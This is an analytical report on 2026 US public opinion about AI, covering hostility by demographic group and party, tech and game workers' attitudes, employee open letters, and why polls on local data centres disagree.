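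Asian Americans are the least hostile group in any of these surveys. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 24% of them expected AI to be bad for society and 30% expected it to be good. White adults were the most negative, with 43% expecting it to be bad, followed by Hispanic adults at 36% and Black adults at 35%. Hispanic and Black respondents were also more often unsure, which lowers their negative share somewhat.

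Asian adults are younger, better paid and better educated on average than other Americans, but they were still more optimistic about AI after the researchers controlled for sex, age, income and education. Heavy chatbot use may be part of the reason, since 70% of them use chatbots and the researchers did not control for use. Among Asian adults, the survey included only English speakers, with a margin of error of 5.6 points.

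### How AI became a party question

In October, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. A majority of Democrats (55%) said AI was bad for them personally, while 57% of Republicans said it was good for them.

A few years earlier, Republicans were more wary of AI than Democrats, who were more likely to tell Pew that they were excited about it, or equally excited and concerned (Tech Brew, 2025). In 2023, 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% nationally, according to Mahoning Matters. These figures imply a share of about 58% among everyone else. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

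Democrats then became more negative about AI than Republicans as the Trump administration embraced the technology. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, wrote that the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and that Democrats' opinion then fell sharply. It linked the change to the administration's support for deregulation and national competitiveness. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he met technology executives at the White House two weeks before the October poll.

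Changes in confidence in government support this account. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and about 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026 this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Some of that change surely reflects who holds the White House. But by then 65% of Democrats also lacked confidence in AI companies, compared with 53% of Republicans, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier.

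Party loyalty can't fully explain hostility to AI, because Republicans became more hostile too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Republicans who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 46% in April 2025 to 52% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share rose from 50% to 59% among Democrats and from 41% to 58% among independents, who have no party line to follow. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that independent voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to view AI unfavourably (64% to 61%).

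Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In October, 26% of adults said the Democrats would handle it better, 19% said the Republicans and 49% said neither (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). The share choosing neither was higher for AI than for any other issue in the poll.

### How concentrated the hostility is

Concentration ratios put these gaps on one scale.

| Group | Survey, 2026 | Group's rate | National rate | Concentration ratio |
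|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | Gallup, May | 47% | 39% | 1.21 |
| Adults under 30 | ABC News, October | 65% | 57% | 1.14 |
| Democrats | ABC News, October | 63% | 57% | 1.11 |
| Women | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 61% | 55% | 1.11 |
| Income under $50,000 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 60% | 55% | 1.09 |
| Republicans | ABC News, October | 47% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Income over $200,000 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 41% | 55% | 0.75 |
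| Asian adults | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 24% | 40% | 0.60 |

No group in the table is more than about a fifth more hostile than the country as a whole. The ratios fall further below 1 than they rise above it, so it is easier to find groups that are unusually friendly to AI than groups that are unusually hostile. Hostility has also become more evenly spread as it has grown. In April 2025 the ratio for people on less than $50,000 was 1.34, which is higher than any ratio in the table.

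Adults under 30 were 20% of the CBS News sample, which the pollster weighted to match the population. They were 1.14 times as likely as the average adult to call AI bad for society, so they make up about 23% of the people who hold that view. People aged 40 and over are less likely than average to hold it but make up more than half of those who do. Women make up about 57% of those who expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, mainly because they are 52% of adults.

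Combining traits identifies groups that are more hostile to AI but smaller. If the differences for age, party and sex simply added up, about 77% of Democratic women under 30 would call AI bad for society, 1.35 times the share among all adults. These women are roughly 5% of adults, so they would make up about 7% of the people who hold that view.

The strongest predictor of hostility to AI in any of these polls is how much people use it. In April 2025, people who rarely or never used AI tools were a majority of adults (59%), but they made up an even larger share (about 75%) of those who expected AI to do more harm than good.

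## Are tech workers more hostile to AI than people in other jobs?

Tech workers are probably not more hostile to AI than people in other jobs, except in the video game industry. Most programmers like the AI tools they work with, and AI researchers are far more optimistic about AI than the public. Game developers have turned sharply against it. But even if every American computing worker thought AI was bad for society, they would make up only about 3% of the Americans who think so.

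Programmers' friendliness to AI fits the national pattern, in which frequent users are the least hostile. Their attitudes are hard to measure, though, because the big surveys of tech workers rely on volunteers and ask about tools, careers or a single industry.

### Programmers mostly like their tools

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website about coding, runs a yearly survey of programmers. More than 49,000 people worldwide took part in 2025, and 33,412 of them rated how favourable they were towards "using AI tools as part of your development workflow". Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 60% were favourable, 20% unfavourable and the rest indifferent or unsure. A year earlier 72% had been favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

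Their main complaint was about quality. Two-thirds had met AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found that debugging AI-written code took more time. Complaints like these can fade as tools improve, and the decline stopped in the next survey. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 62% of 14,428 respondents were favourable and 22% unfavourable. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 71% of people who use AI every day were positive.

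In the meantime, the survey had changed "favorable" to "somewhat favorable" and "unfavorable" to "somewhat unfavorable", which makes the milder answers less attractive to people with settled opinions. The new wording may explain why the "very favorable" share rose from 23% to 32%, but it should also have raised the "very unfavorable" share, which fell from 10% to 7%. Strong dislike of AI tools therefore seems to have become rarer among the developers who answer this survey.

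Stack Overflow also announced that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%. Most of that jump probably comes from a change in the question. In 2025 people chose between degrees of trust and distrust in the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026 they could say that they trusted the output when they could easily verify it, and 48% chose that answer. A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

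Respondents to this survey may differ from other programmers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Developers who take their questions to a chatbot have less reason to visit, and 64% of respondents said they now come less often for simple questions. If keen AI users have stopped visiting, the survey overstates hostility. But it could also understate hostility, because programmers who have lost interest in the profession are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

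Whatever the bias, developers' opinions have not moved with the public's. Gallup's national measure of hostility to AI fell between 2023 and 2025, but developers became less favourable towards their AI tools in the second half of that period. The national measure then rose by eight points, while the unfavourable share among developers rose by only one.

Seniority made little difference among working developers. In 2025, 19% of those in their first five years of work were unfavourable towards AI, as were 20% of those with more than ten years' experience. People still learning to code were more negative, at 26%.

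### Game developers have turned against it

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly gathering of the video game industry in San Francisco, surveyed more than 2,300 game professionals in late 2025 for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of those who answered, 54% lived in the United States. When asked what impact generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, was having on the game industry, 52% said negative, 30% said mixed and 7% said positive.

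Two years earlier, 18% had said negative and 21% positive. GDC cautions that changes to the survey make comparisons between years difficult. But one change probably hid part of the rise in negative answers, because the organisers reached out to more investors, marketers and other business staff, who are friendlier to AI than the people who make the games.

| Negative about generative AI's impact on the game industry | |
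|---|---|
| Visual and technical artists | 64% |
| Game designers and writers | 63% |
| Game programmers | 59% |
| All respondents | 52% |

Artists, whose work image generators imitate, are the most negative group in the survey, but programmers are only five points behind. With roughly 370 artists and 390 programmers surveyed, a gap that size could be due to chance.

Programmers are the best group in GDC's survey to compare with Stack Overflow's respondents, because they have much the same skills. Yet 59% of GDC's programmers were negative about AI, while 22% of Stack Overflow's respondents were unfavourable. Part of the difference must come from the question, since a programmer can value a coding assistant and still think that AI is filling the shops with bad games. Part of it probably comes from the industry, since game programmers work beside artists and writers, and 28% of GDC's respondents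 had lost a job in the previous two years.

Game workers' reasons also differ from those of other programmers. GDC asked respondents to describe what guides their decisions about using AI, and about 30% of the more than 1,600 who answered opposed using it in any capacity. Their biggest objections were to where the training data comes from, how much energy AI consumes and the risk that it will replace jobs. Better models would not resolve the concern about training data and may increase the risk to jobs.

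Few games employers have openly blamed AI for layoffs. Among respondents whose employers gave reasons, about 6% were told that automation or AI was one, while 43% were told "restructuring". When GDC asked respondents what they thought had caused the layoffs, they often cited AI adoption, along with mismanagement, greed and tariffs.

GDC concludes that game professionals like generative AI less the more they know about it, but its own figures suggest otherwise. Among business professionals, 58% use AI tools, more than in almost any other group in the industry, and people in business operations and services were among the most likely to call AI's impact positive, at 19%. At game studios, only 30% use AI. Opinion worsened over three years, but many things besides knowledge changed in that time.

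### Designers, managers and founders

Noam Segal, a user researcher, and Lenny Rachitsky, who publishes a newsletter about product development and careers, survey tech workers every year. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as "thousands of workers" in product management, engineering, design, research, marketing, data and sales. Readers of a careers newsletter are likely to be more ambitious than their colleagues, so the respondents may not be typical of tech workers.

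In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked people how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. Almost half (49%) felt "amplified", able to do more and better work, while 14% felt "destabilized" and 5% "diminished". The two negative answers total 19%, far fewer than the half of the workforce that Segal and Rachitsky describe as shaken. Most of the rest said their role was changing in a way they did not see as clearly good or bad.

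The survey also grouped respondents by the emotions they reported about AI. The "resentful" group made up 12% of respondents, all of whom had ticked that they felt resentful at being pressured to use AI. This is the closest thing to hostility in the survey, and it is partly a complaint about bosses. One director of product recalled adopting new technology out of excitement, but said the message now was to use AI or lose your job.

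Differences between roles were wide:

- Among founders, 15% were anxious about their job security. Among researchers, who in this survey study a product's users, the figure was 51%.
- Designers were the most likely to feel overwhelmed by the pace of change (63%) and tired (61%).
- Fear of losing a job to AI was highest among data analysts (38%) and researchers (36%), against 22% of all respondents.
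- Founders were the most optimistic about their own careers, at 71%, compared with 49% overall.

Founders own what AI helps them build, while an employee whose output doubles may get only a higher target. Tech workers' most common fear about AI was that employers would expect more work for the same pay (51%). Far fewer feared losing a job to it. The survey probably overstates founders' optimism somewhat because, as Segal and Rachitsky point out, it leaves out people whose companies failed.

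GDC found a similar pattern by seniority in the games industry. Upper managers were more likely to use AI than rank-and-file staff (47% to 29%). Executives were also more likely to think its impact was positive (19%, against 7% of all respondents), though most did not. Seniority seems to matter at least as much as whether someone works in technology.

A worker's own experience of AI may matter more than their role. Segal and Rachitsky compared career optimism between groups, measuring the gaps in standard deviations, which reflect how widely answers usually vary. The gap was 0.56 between founders or executives and everyone else, and 1.55 between people whom AI had "amplified" and people it had "diminished". Some of the larger gap is circular, since people who feel low about work will answer both questions negatively.

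### Liking a tool is different from approving of AI

Surveys found that 22% of developers dislike AI tools and 57% of adults call AI bad for society. These figures don't reliably show that developers are much friendlier to AI, because the surveys asked about different things. For the same reason, a similar comparison can't reliably show that game developers are about as hostile as everyone else.

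| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Negative | Middle or unsure | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,428 volunteers, worldwide | AI tools in their own work | 22% | 17% | 62% |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | Thousands of tech workers | How AI changed their view of themselves at work | 19% | 31% | 49% |
| GDC, late 2025 | Over 2,300 game professionals, 54% in the US | AI's impact on the game industry | 52% | 30% | 7% |
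| Gallup, May 2026 | 3,270 American adults, probability | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |

In YouGov's spring poll, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect was 18 points lower for their own lives than for society. If the same gap holds for developers, about 40% of them would expect AI to harm society, which is only somewhat below the national figure. This estimate is guesswork, since a tool at work is only one part of a person's life. But it shows that developers could be enthusiastic about coding assistants and still be about as hostile to AI as other people.

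The emotions people reported are a little easier to compare. Segal and Rachitsky asked tech workers to tick any words that described how they felt about AI in their work, and 64% ticked "excited". When YouGov asked the public a similar question about advances in AI, 16% did. The gap is too large for differences in wording to explain entirely. But 77% of the tech workers picked at least one positive and one negative emotion, and only 33% felt hopeful.

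National and industry surveys also cover different countries. Nearly half of GDC's respondents live outside the United States, and Stack Overflow had respondents from 169 countries. GDC reports a margin of error of 3 points, but that assumes a random sample. Conference organisers mostly reach people they already know, and 55% of GDC's respondents had attended the conference in the past ten years.

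### People who research AI are far more optimistic

Pew Research Center avoided the problem of mismatched questions in a study published in April 2025 by asking 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences, and interviewed both groups between August and October 2024.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. If concern is a fair measure of hostility, the experts' concentration ratio is about 0.3 (15% divided by 51%), far lower than that of any group in national polls.

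These experts are unusual among tech workers because they chose AI as a career, often before it was fashionable, and their incomes depend on it. A web developer whose employer has just bought a coding agent is in a different position. The study also found that 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the gap between men and women in national polls persists among people who know the technology well. Since most experts in the field are men, the group's optimism partly reflects its sex ratio as well as its knowledge of AI.

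### Teachers, clerks and manual workers

Fewer surveys of this kind cover other occupations. In autumn 2023, Pew Research Center asked 2,531 American public school teachers whether AI tools did more harm or more good in schools. A quarter said more harm, 6% said more good, 32% saw an equal mix and 35% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, about 40% said more harm, the same as Gallup's national figure for AI in general that year. Teachers were therefore about as hostile as the general public, though they were asked a narrower question and most of the recent change in opinion came later.

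For office and manual work, the best evidence concerns fear of losing one's job. Researchers often explain that fear by an occupation's exposure to AI, a score for how much of the work AI could help with. The most widely used score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. They took a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For every task, they asked whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Some tasks passed with a chatbot alone, others only if someone built extra software around the model. In a common version of the score, tasks of the second kind count half:

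exposure = (tasks AI speeds up directly + ½ × tasks it speeds up with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could speed up four, such as drafting letters, and with extra software it could speed up four more, such as updating records. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the clerk's score is (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. A roofer who could use a chatbot only for writing estimates might score 0.1. Programmers and writers score high, and most manual workers score low.

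The score measures time saved, not jobs lost or workers' attitudes to AI. If a programmer finishes tasks in half the time, the employer may cut staff or order more software.

In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis matched these scores to Gallup's nationally representative panel of employed adults, using four waves between 2023 and early 2026. Workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to fear that AI would displace them, and the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. Frequent users of AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to expect to lose their jobs within five years, even though people who use AI more tend to have a better opinion of it.

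Tech workers use AI heavily and work in jobs exposed to it, so they could well be both more frightened and less hostile than other workers.

Hostility to AI doesn't track exposure across education levels either. People without a degree do most of the country's manual work, which has low exposure to AI, yet they are somewhat more hostile to it than graduates. They also used to worry more than graduates that technology would make their jobs obsolete, but in August 2023 Gallup found that graduates had become about as worried. If exposure produced hostility, graduates should by now be the more hostile group.

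Some office workers have more reason to fear AI than programmers do. Research by Sam Manning, one of Eloundou's co-authors, identified about 6.1 million American workers who are heavily exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January. Many do clerical and administrative work, about 86% are women, and they tend to be older, with little savings and few other employers nearby. They outnumber the country's computing workers. If threatened livelihoods drive the backlash, these workers are as relevant to it as software engineers.

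Most workers still think their own jobs are safe. In a 2025 Gallup survey of employees, half thought it "not at all likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. But the share who thought it somewhat or very likely rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in early 2026, Fortune reported. On a different question, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. By that standard, the 22% of Segal and Rachitsky's tech workers who feared losing a job to AI is no higher than average, though they picked the fear from a list instead of answering a direct question.

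### Layoffs and employers

Tech workers made up 6% of employed workers in a Gallup study but 13% of those who had been laid off, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Holdouts in Tech Face 3 Times Higher Layoff Odds, Gallup Finds*. Gallup also found that tech workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have lost their jobs as those who used it at least monthly. Employers may have dismissed people who avoided AI, or they may have cut jobs in which AI was little use.

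Surveys of tech workers could understate hostility to AI. If people who avoid AI dislike it and are more likely to lose their jobs, a survey of those still employed will miss some of the most hostile. Segal and Rachitsky's burnout figures describe people working in tech, and Stack Overflow's question concerns AI tools at work. An engineer who has spent a year looking for a job is less likely to respond to either survey.

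The employer also affects how a worker in an exposed job feels. Makridis followed the same people over several years and compared each person with their earlier self, which rules out fixed differences such as personality. Heavy use of AI was associated with a smaller increase in fear among workers who felt respected (by 6.8 points) or who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing (by 11.1 points). Among people who rarely used AI, good management made little difference.

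Fear of losing jobs to AI may be best founded at large employers. Gallup found that at organisations with at least 10,000 staff that had adopted AI, 33% of employees said the workforce was shrinking and 30% said it was growing. At organisations of that size that had not adopted AI, 23% said it was shrinking and 36% said it was growing. Segal and Rachitsky found that worry about layoffs was greatest at companies with more than 10,000 people. The gains from AI at work go disproportionately to people who were already doing well. Employees who use it say it makes them faster and more creative, and they are more likely to have held good jobs to begin with (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*).

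### The most that tech workers could contribute

There are so few tech workers that their level of hostility to AI has only a limited effect on the total number of opponents. Assuming that all of them are hostile gives the largest share of AI's opponents they could make up.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys American employers, counts about 5.2 million people in computer and mathematical occupations. That is about 1.9% of the adult population, which the Census Bureau estimates at about 267 million. In the October poll for ABC News, 57% of adults, or about 152 million people, called AI bad for society.

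5.2 million ÷ 152 million = 3.4%

If computing workers were exactly as hostile as everyone else, they would be 1.9% of the opponents. Making them unanimous adds only 1.5 points.

The official count leaves out the self-employed and anyone at a technology company who doesn't work in computing. Gallup's figure of 6% of employed workers covers the industry more broadly. About six in ten adults have jobs, so tech workers by Gallup's definition are around 3.6% of adults. The table gives the ceiling for both definitions and three measures of hostility.

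| Greatest possible share of opponents | Computing occupations (1.9% of adults) | Technology industry (3.6% of adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 57% who call AI bad for society | 3.4% | 6% |
| Of the 39% who say it does more harm than good (Gallup) | 5% | 9% |
| Of the 17% who call it extremely bad for society | 11% | 21% |

The familiar account is most likely to hold in the last row, because people with the strongest views are the most vocal. Even there, at least 79% of the strongest opponents work outside technology or do not work. Tech workers' true shares must be well below these upper limits, because most programmers like the tools and some surely like AI's effect on society too.

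### What open letters show

Public protests by technology company employees account for much of the impression that the industry is in revolt against AI. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter that accused the company of rushing AI development at the expense of democracy, jobs and the climate. They asked Amazon to power its AI with clean energy, give staff a say in how it uses the technology, and not let it be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

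The signers were roughly 0.3% of Amazon's approximately 350,000 corporate employees. That is a poor estimate of how many employees agree with them, because signing a letter against an employer is risky and many who share the signers' views will never have seen it. A petition gives a minimum count of people who care enough to act, so it is better evidence of how strongly some people hold an opinion than of how common the opinion is.

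The signers' demands matter as much as their number. Amazon's signers wanted conditions on AI, most of which would still let the company build it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. They opened by saying that they "believe in the potential of AI technology", so counting them as hostile to AI would be a mistake. Their warning is credible, even with so few signers, because they had seen the work from inside.

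Small groups can still change what a company does. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, about 4% of the staff of its parent company, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. They objected to a military use of a technology that many of them were building. Google did not renew the contract.

Union campaigns attract more people, with more varied motives. Among GDC's American respondents, 82% supported unions for game workers, as did 88% of those who had lost a job in the past two years. Only 52% of all respondents thought generative AI was harming the industry, so many of the people who want a union must have reasons other than AI. One in ten respondents had already joined an industry-wide union.

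## How many Americans oppose data centres, and why do polls disagree?

In the summer of 2026, between 41% and 75% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, depending on the poll, but nearly every poll put support at about a quarter. Pollsters differ mainly in how they count people with no firm view.

### The change since 2025

As recently as March 2025, most voters were in favour of building data centres. Change Research, which surveys registered voters online, has asked three times about building them across the country, in the respondent's local area and on property near their home. The table shows the results, from *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

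| Support / oppose | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| On property near home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Opposition rose by 39 points on both the national and the local question, so voters turned against data centres in general as well as against living beside one.

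Heatmap has the best record of when opposition grew, because its pollster, Embold Research, asked registered voters an identically worded question four times. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 42% opposed a nearby data centre in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% on 8–13 August. Opposition rose fastest between February and May, then slowed.

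The Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which uses a probability sample, asks whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. The share who said they did rose from 62% in January to 69% in April and 71% in May, then more slowly to 73% in July.

Pew Research Center asks about the effects of data centres. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares Pew's January survey with one of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Pew's measure of concern about AI itself barely changed in the year to June.

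### Polls that disagree

In January, Plautz and Marshall reported that 28% of adults in POLITICO's poll opposed a new data centre within three miles of their home, and 37% supported one. Two months later, Gallup found 71% opposed and 27% in favour. When POLITICO repeated its question in July, 41% were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

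Other polls fall in between. The Next Web's *Most Americans don’t want an AI data centre next door* describes an Ipsos survey commissioned by the property company Redfin. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites a YouGov poll for The Economist, and Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) covers likely voters. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute published its June survey as *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026).

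The widest gap between polls came in August. POLITICO's pollster, Public First, surveyed adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centres, and found 46% opposed (*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). Heatmap's poll, conducted the same week, found 75% opposed.

| Poll | Field dates, 2026 | Respondents | The data centre in question | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure |
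|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, in Plautz and Marshall | 16–19 January | 2,093 adults, online | New, within three miles of home | 28% | 37% | 36% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | Adults | In your area, to support AI technology | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Change Research | 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters, online | In the local area | 65% | 25–26% | about 10% |
| Redfin, in The Next Web | May | 4,000 residents | For AI, in the neighbourhood | 53% | 34% | 13% |
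| YouGov, in RealClearPolling | About June | Americans | New, in the community | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| National Security Institute | June | Over 3,200 adults | New, in your local area, to support AI technology | 65% | under 20% | over 15% |
| POLITICO, in the Washington Examiner | July | Adults | Within three miles of home | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| Emerson College Polling | 19–20 July | 1,100 likely voters | In or near the community | 63% | 27% | 10% |
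| ITIF | 8–12 August | 2,007 adults, online | New, in the community | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters, by text | New, near where they live | 75% | | |

### The neutral answer and the month

The polls disagree mostly because some offer a neutral answer and others don't. Public First lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and about a third of POLITICO's respondents do so. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose, with no neutral one, and only 2% gave no opinion.

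One way to remove this difference is to count only the people who took a side. Among them, 63% were opposed in POLITICO's July poll, 64% in ITIF's, 70% in Emerson's and 72% in Gallup's. In polls since March, opposition ranges from 41% to 71% of all respondents, a gap of 30 points. Among people who took a side, the gap is fewer than 20 points. These ranges leave out Heatmap's August poll, for which there is no full support figure.

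Offering a neutral answer lowers opposition but hardly changes support. Gallup and ITIF found almost the same support, 27% and 26%, but their figures for opposition differed by 25 points. People without a firm view therefore seem to lean heavily against a local data centre when they have to choose. On AI itself, people with mixed views lean favourable.

Emerson's poll of likely voters also offered a neutral answer, but only 10% chose it, perhaps because they follow the subject more closely than other adults do.

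Polls differ on support mostly because they were taken in different months. In polls from November to January, support for a local data centre ranged from 33% to 40%, including 40% in a Harvard and MIT survey covered in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). From March onwards, it was usually 24% to 27%. POLITICO's January poll and Gallup's March poll therefore differ partly because opinion changed quickly between them.

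The month can't account for Redfin's result. Ipsos interviewed its respondents two months after Gallup and found opposition 18 points lower.

### The wording of the question

Mentioning AI in the question makes little difference. In April, Change Research tested two wordings, one in which data centres power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and one in which they "store information and process data". On the national question, 55% of those given the AI wording opposed building data centres, compared with 51% for the other wording. If each version went to half the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The differences were minimal on the local and near-home questions.

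Telling people what a data centre is for changes their answers more when the purpose is something other than AI. When ITIF asked about building more data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% opposed. For training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% opposed. ITIF describes the first result as majority support, but 42% is only a plurality. Most people probably assume that a new data centre is for AI, so mentioning AI gives them little new information, while mentioning banking corrects the assumption.

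Mentioning Donald Trump changes answers more than mentioning AI does. In POLITICO's January poll, 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed a plan to build more data centres in the United States. Only 28% backed a push by Trump to develop AI models by building more data centres. The second question added both AI and Trump, but Change Research's test suggests that the word "AI" accounts for only a few points of the difference.

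Telling people how much water and electricity a data centre uses seems to have little effect on whether they oppose it. The Caltech experiment of December 2025 gave some respondents these figures. Over 60% opposed a "hyperscale" (very large) data centre, and different descriptions barely changed the result (Clark and Halsey, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*).

Within a single survey, people are more opposed to data centres closer to home. Change Research's respondents were 12 points more opposed to a data centre in their local area than to building across the country, and another 8 or 9 points more opposed to one near their home. YouGov found a similar 12-point gap. In its survey, 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country, while 60% opposed one in their community. But nearness doesn't explain why pollsters disagree. POLITICO and Redfin asked about places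 very close to home, three miles away or in the neighbourhood, and found less opposition than Gallup, which asked about "your area".

Pollsters sometimes describe the subject before asking about it. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) opens with the statement that the industry is building "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI. "Massive" could make people warier and "needed" could make them more accepting, so the net effect is hard to guess.

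The answers a poll offers can change the result far more than its introduction does. Marquette tells respondents that companies are investing billions of dollars in data centres, then offers two positions. In July, 73% chose the position that the costs outweigh the benefits. In the same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,202 registered voters that included a middle position. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 42% chose this middle position, that data centres bring benefits but need stronger rules, while 29% thought the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, and 14% thought communities should support construction.

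ARI combined the first two groups and reported that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits. A supporter of data centres could combine the first and last groups and report that 56% see benefits in them.

### Who answers, and in what company

There is no clear difference between polls of all adults and polls of registered or likely voters. Gallup's March poll of adults found more opposition than Change Research's April poll of registered voters. In June and July, the National Security Institute's poll of adults and Emerson's poll of likely voters found levels of opposition within two points of each other.

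The polls that found the least opposition also presented the data centre as one item in a list of possible developments. POLITICO also asked about train stations, highways and shopping malls, Redfin about apartment blocks, and ITIF about nine other kinds of building. People may judge a data centre in such a list as one more large building, and the alternatives may make it seem less alarming. This is only a pattern across pollsters, and the list may not be the cause, since Public First's polls also offered a neutral answer.

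Data centres do badly even when a poll lists them alongside other facilities. In ITIF's poll, a power plant or electric infrastructure had slightly more supporters than opponents, and a warehouse had nearly twice as many supporters as opponents. Gallup found that 71% opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Since 2001, Gallup has never found more than 63% opposed to a local nuclear plant.

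### Party, sex, age and education

Democrats oppose data centres most, but Republicans are far from enthusiastic.

| 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose one in their area (Gallup, March) | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Oppose one in their local area (Change Research, April) | 73–76% | | 53–55% |
| Costs outweigh benefits (Marquette Law School Poll, July) | 80% | 72% | 66% |

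The party gap on data centres ranges from 14 to about 20 points, similar to the 16-point gap on whether AI is bad for society. Heatmap's August poll found opponents outnumbering supporters in every party group, by 43 points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats.

Harris and Trump voters may be moving apart on data centres. In POLITICO's poll, opposition rose from 33% to 53% among Harris voters between January and July, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. Although Trump himself is enthusiastic about data centres, his voters' support fell from 45% to 34%, according to BTW Media, leaving them evenly divided.

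Gallup found that 55% of women and 43% of men were strongly opposed to data centres. Opposition ranged from 63% in the West to 76% in the Midwest.

Polls disagree on how opposition varies with age. Gallup found no meaningful difference between age groups in March. Among Redfin's respondents, 65% of baby boomers but only 42% of Gen Z opposed a data centre in their neighbourhood. Heatmap's May survey found the reverse, and Meyer (2026) wrote in *The Backlash to the Boom* that adults under 34 stood out for their opposition in nearly all of Heatmap's polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found young adults the most opposed, and the National Security Institute described their opposition as intense.

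Most of this evidence suggests that young adults are now at least as opposed as older adults, which fits their greater hostility to AI. Redfin's result may differ from the others because its survey was about housing, and older people more often own a home whose value they want to protect, but this is a guess.

The polls are no clearer on education. Emerson found 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed, against 37% of those with a high school degree. The Rainey Center, a policy group that wants to build support for data centres, found in May that graduates viewed them more favourably than other voters did, by 36% to 24%. Gallup found no meaningful difference by education. Because these results conflict, a degree is probably a poor guide to a person's view of data centres.

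Supporters of data centres are now so scarce that the National Security Institute used its July survey of 1,991 adults to find out who they are. In its June survey, supporters most often explained their view with the words "jobs", "community" and "future", and opponents with "water", "resources" and "environment". Judging by the other polls, supporters are more likely than average to be men and to be Republicans.

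### How settled are these views?

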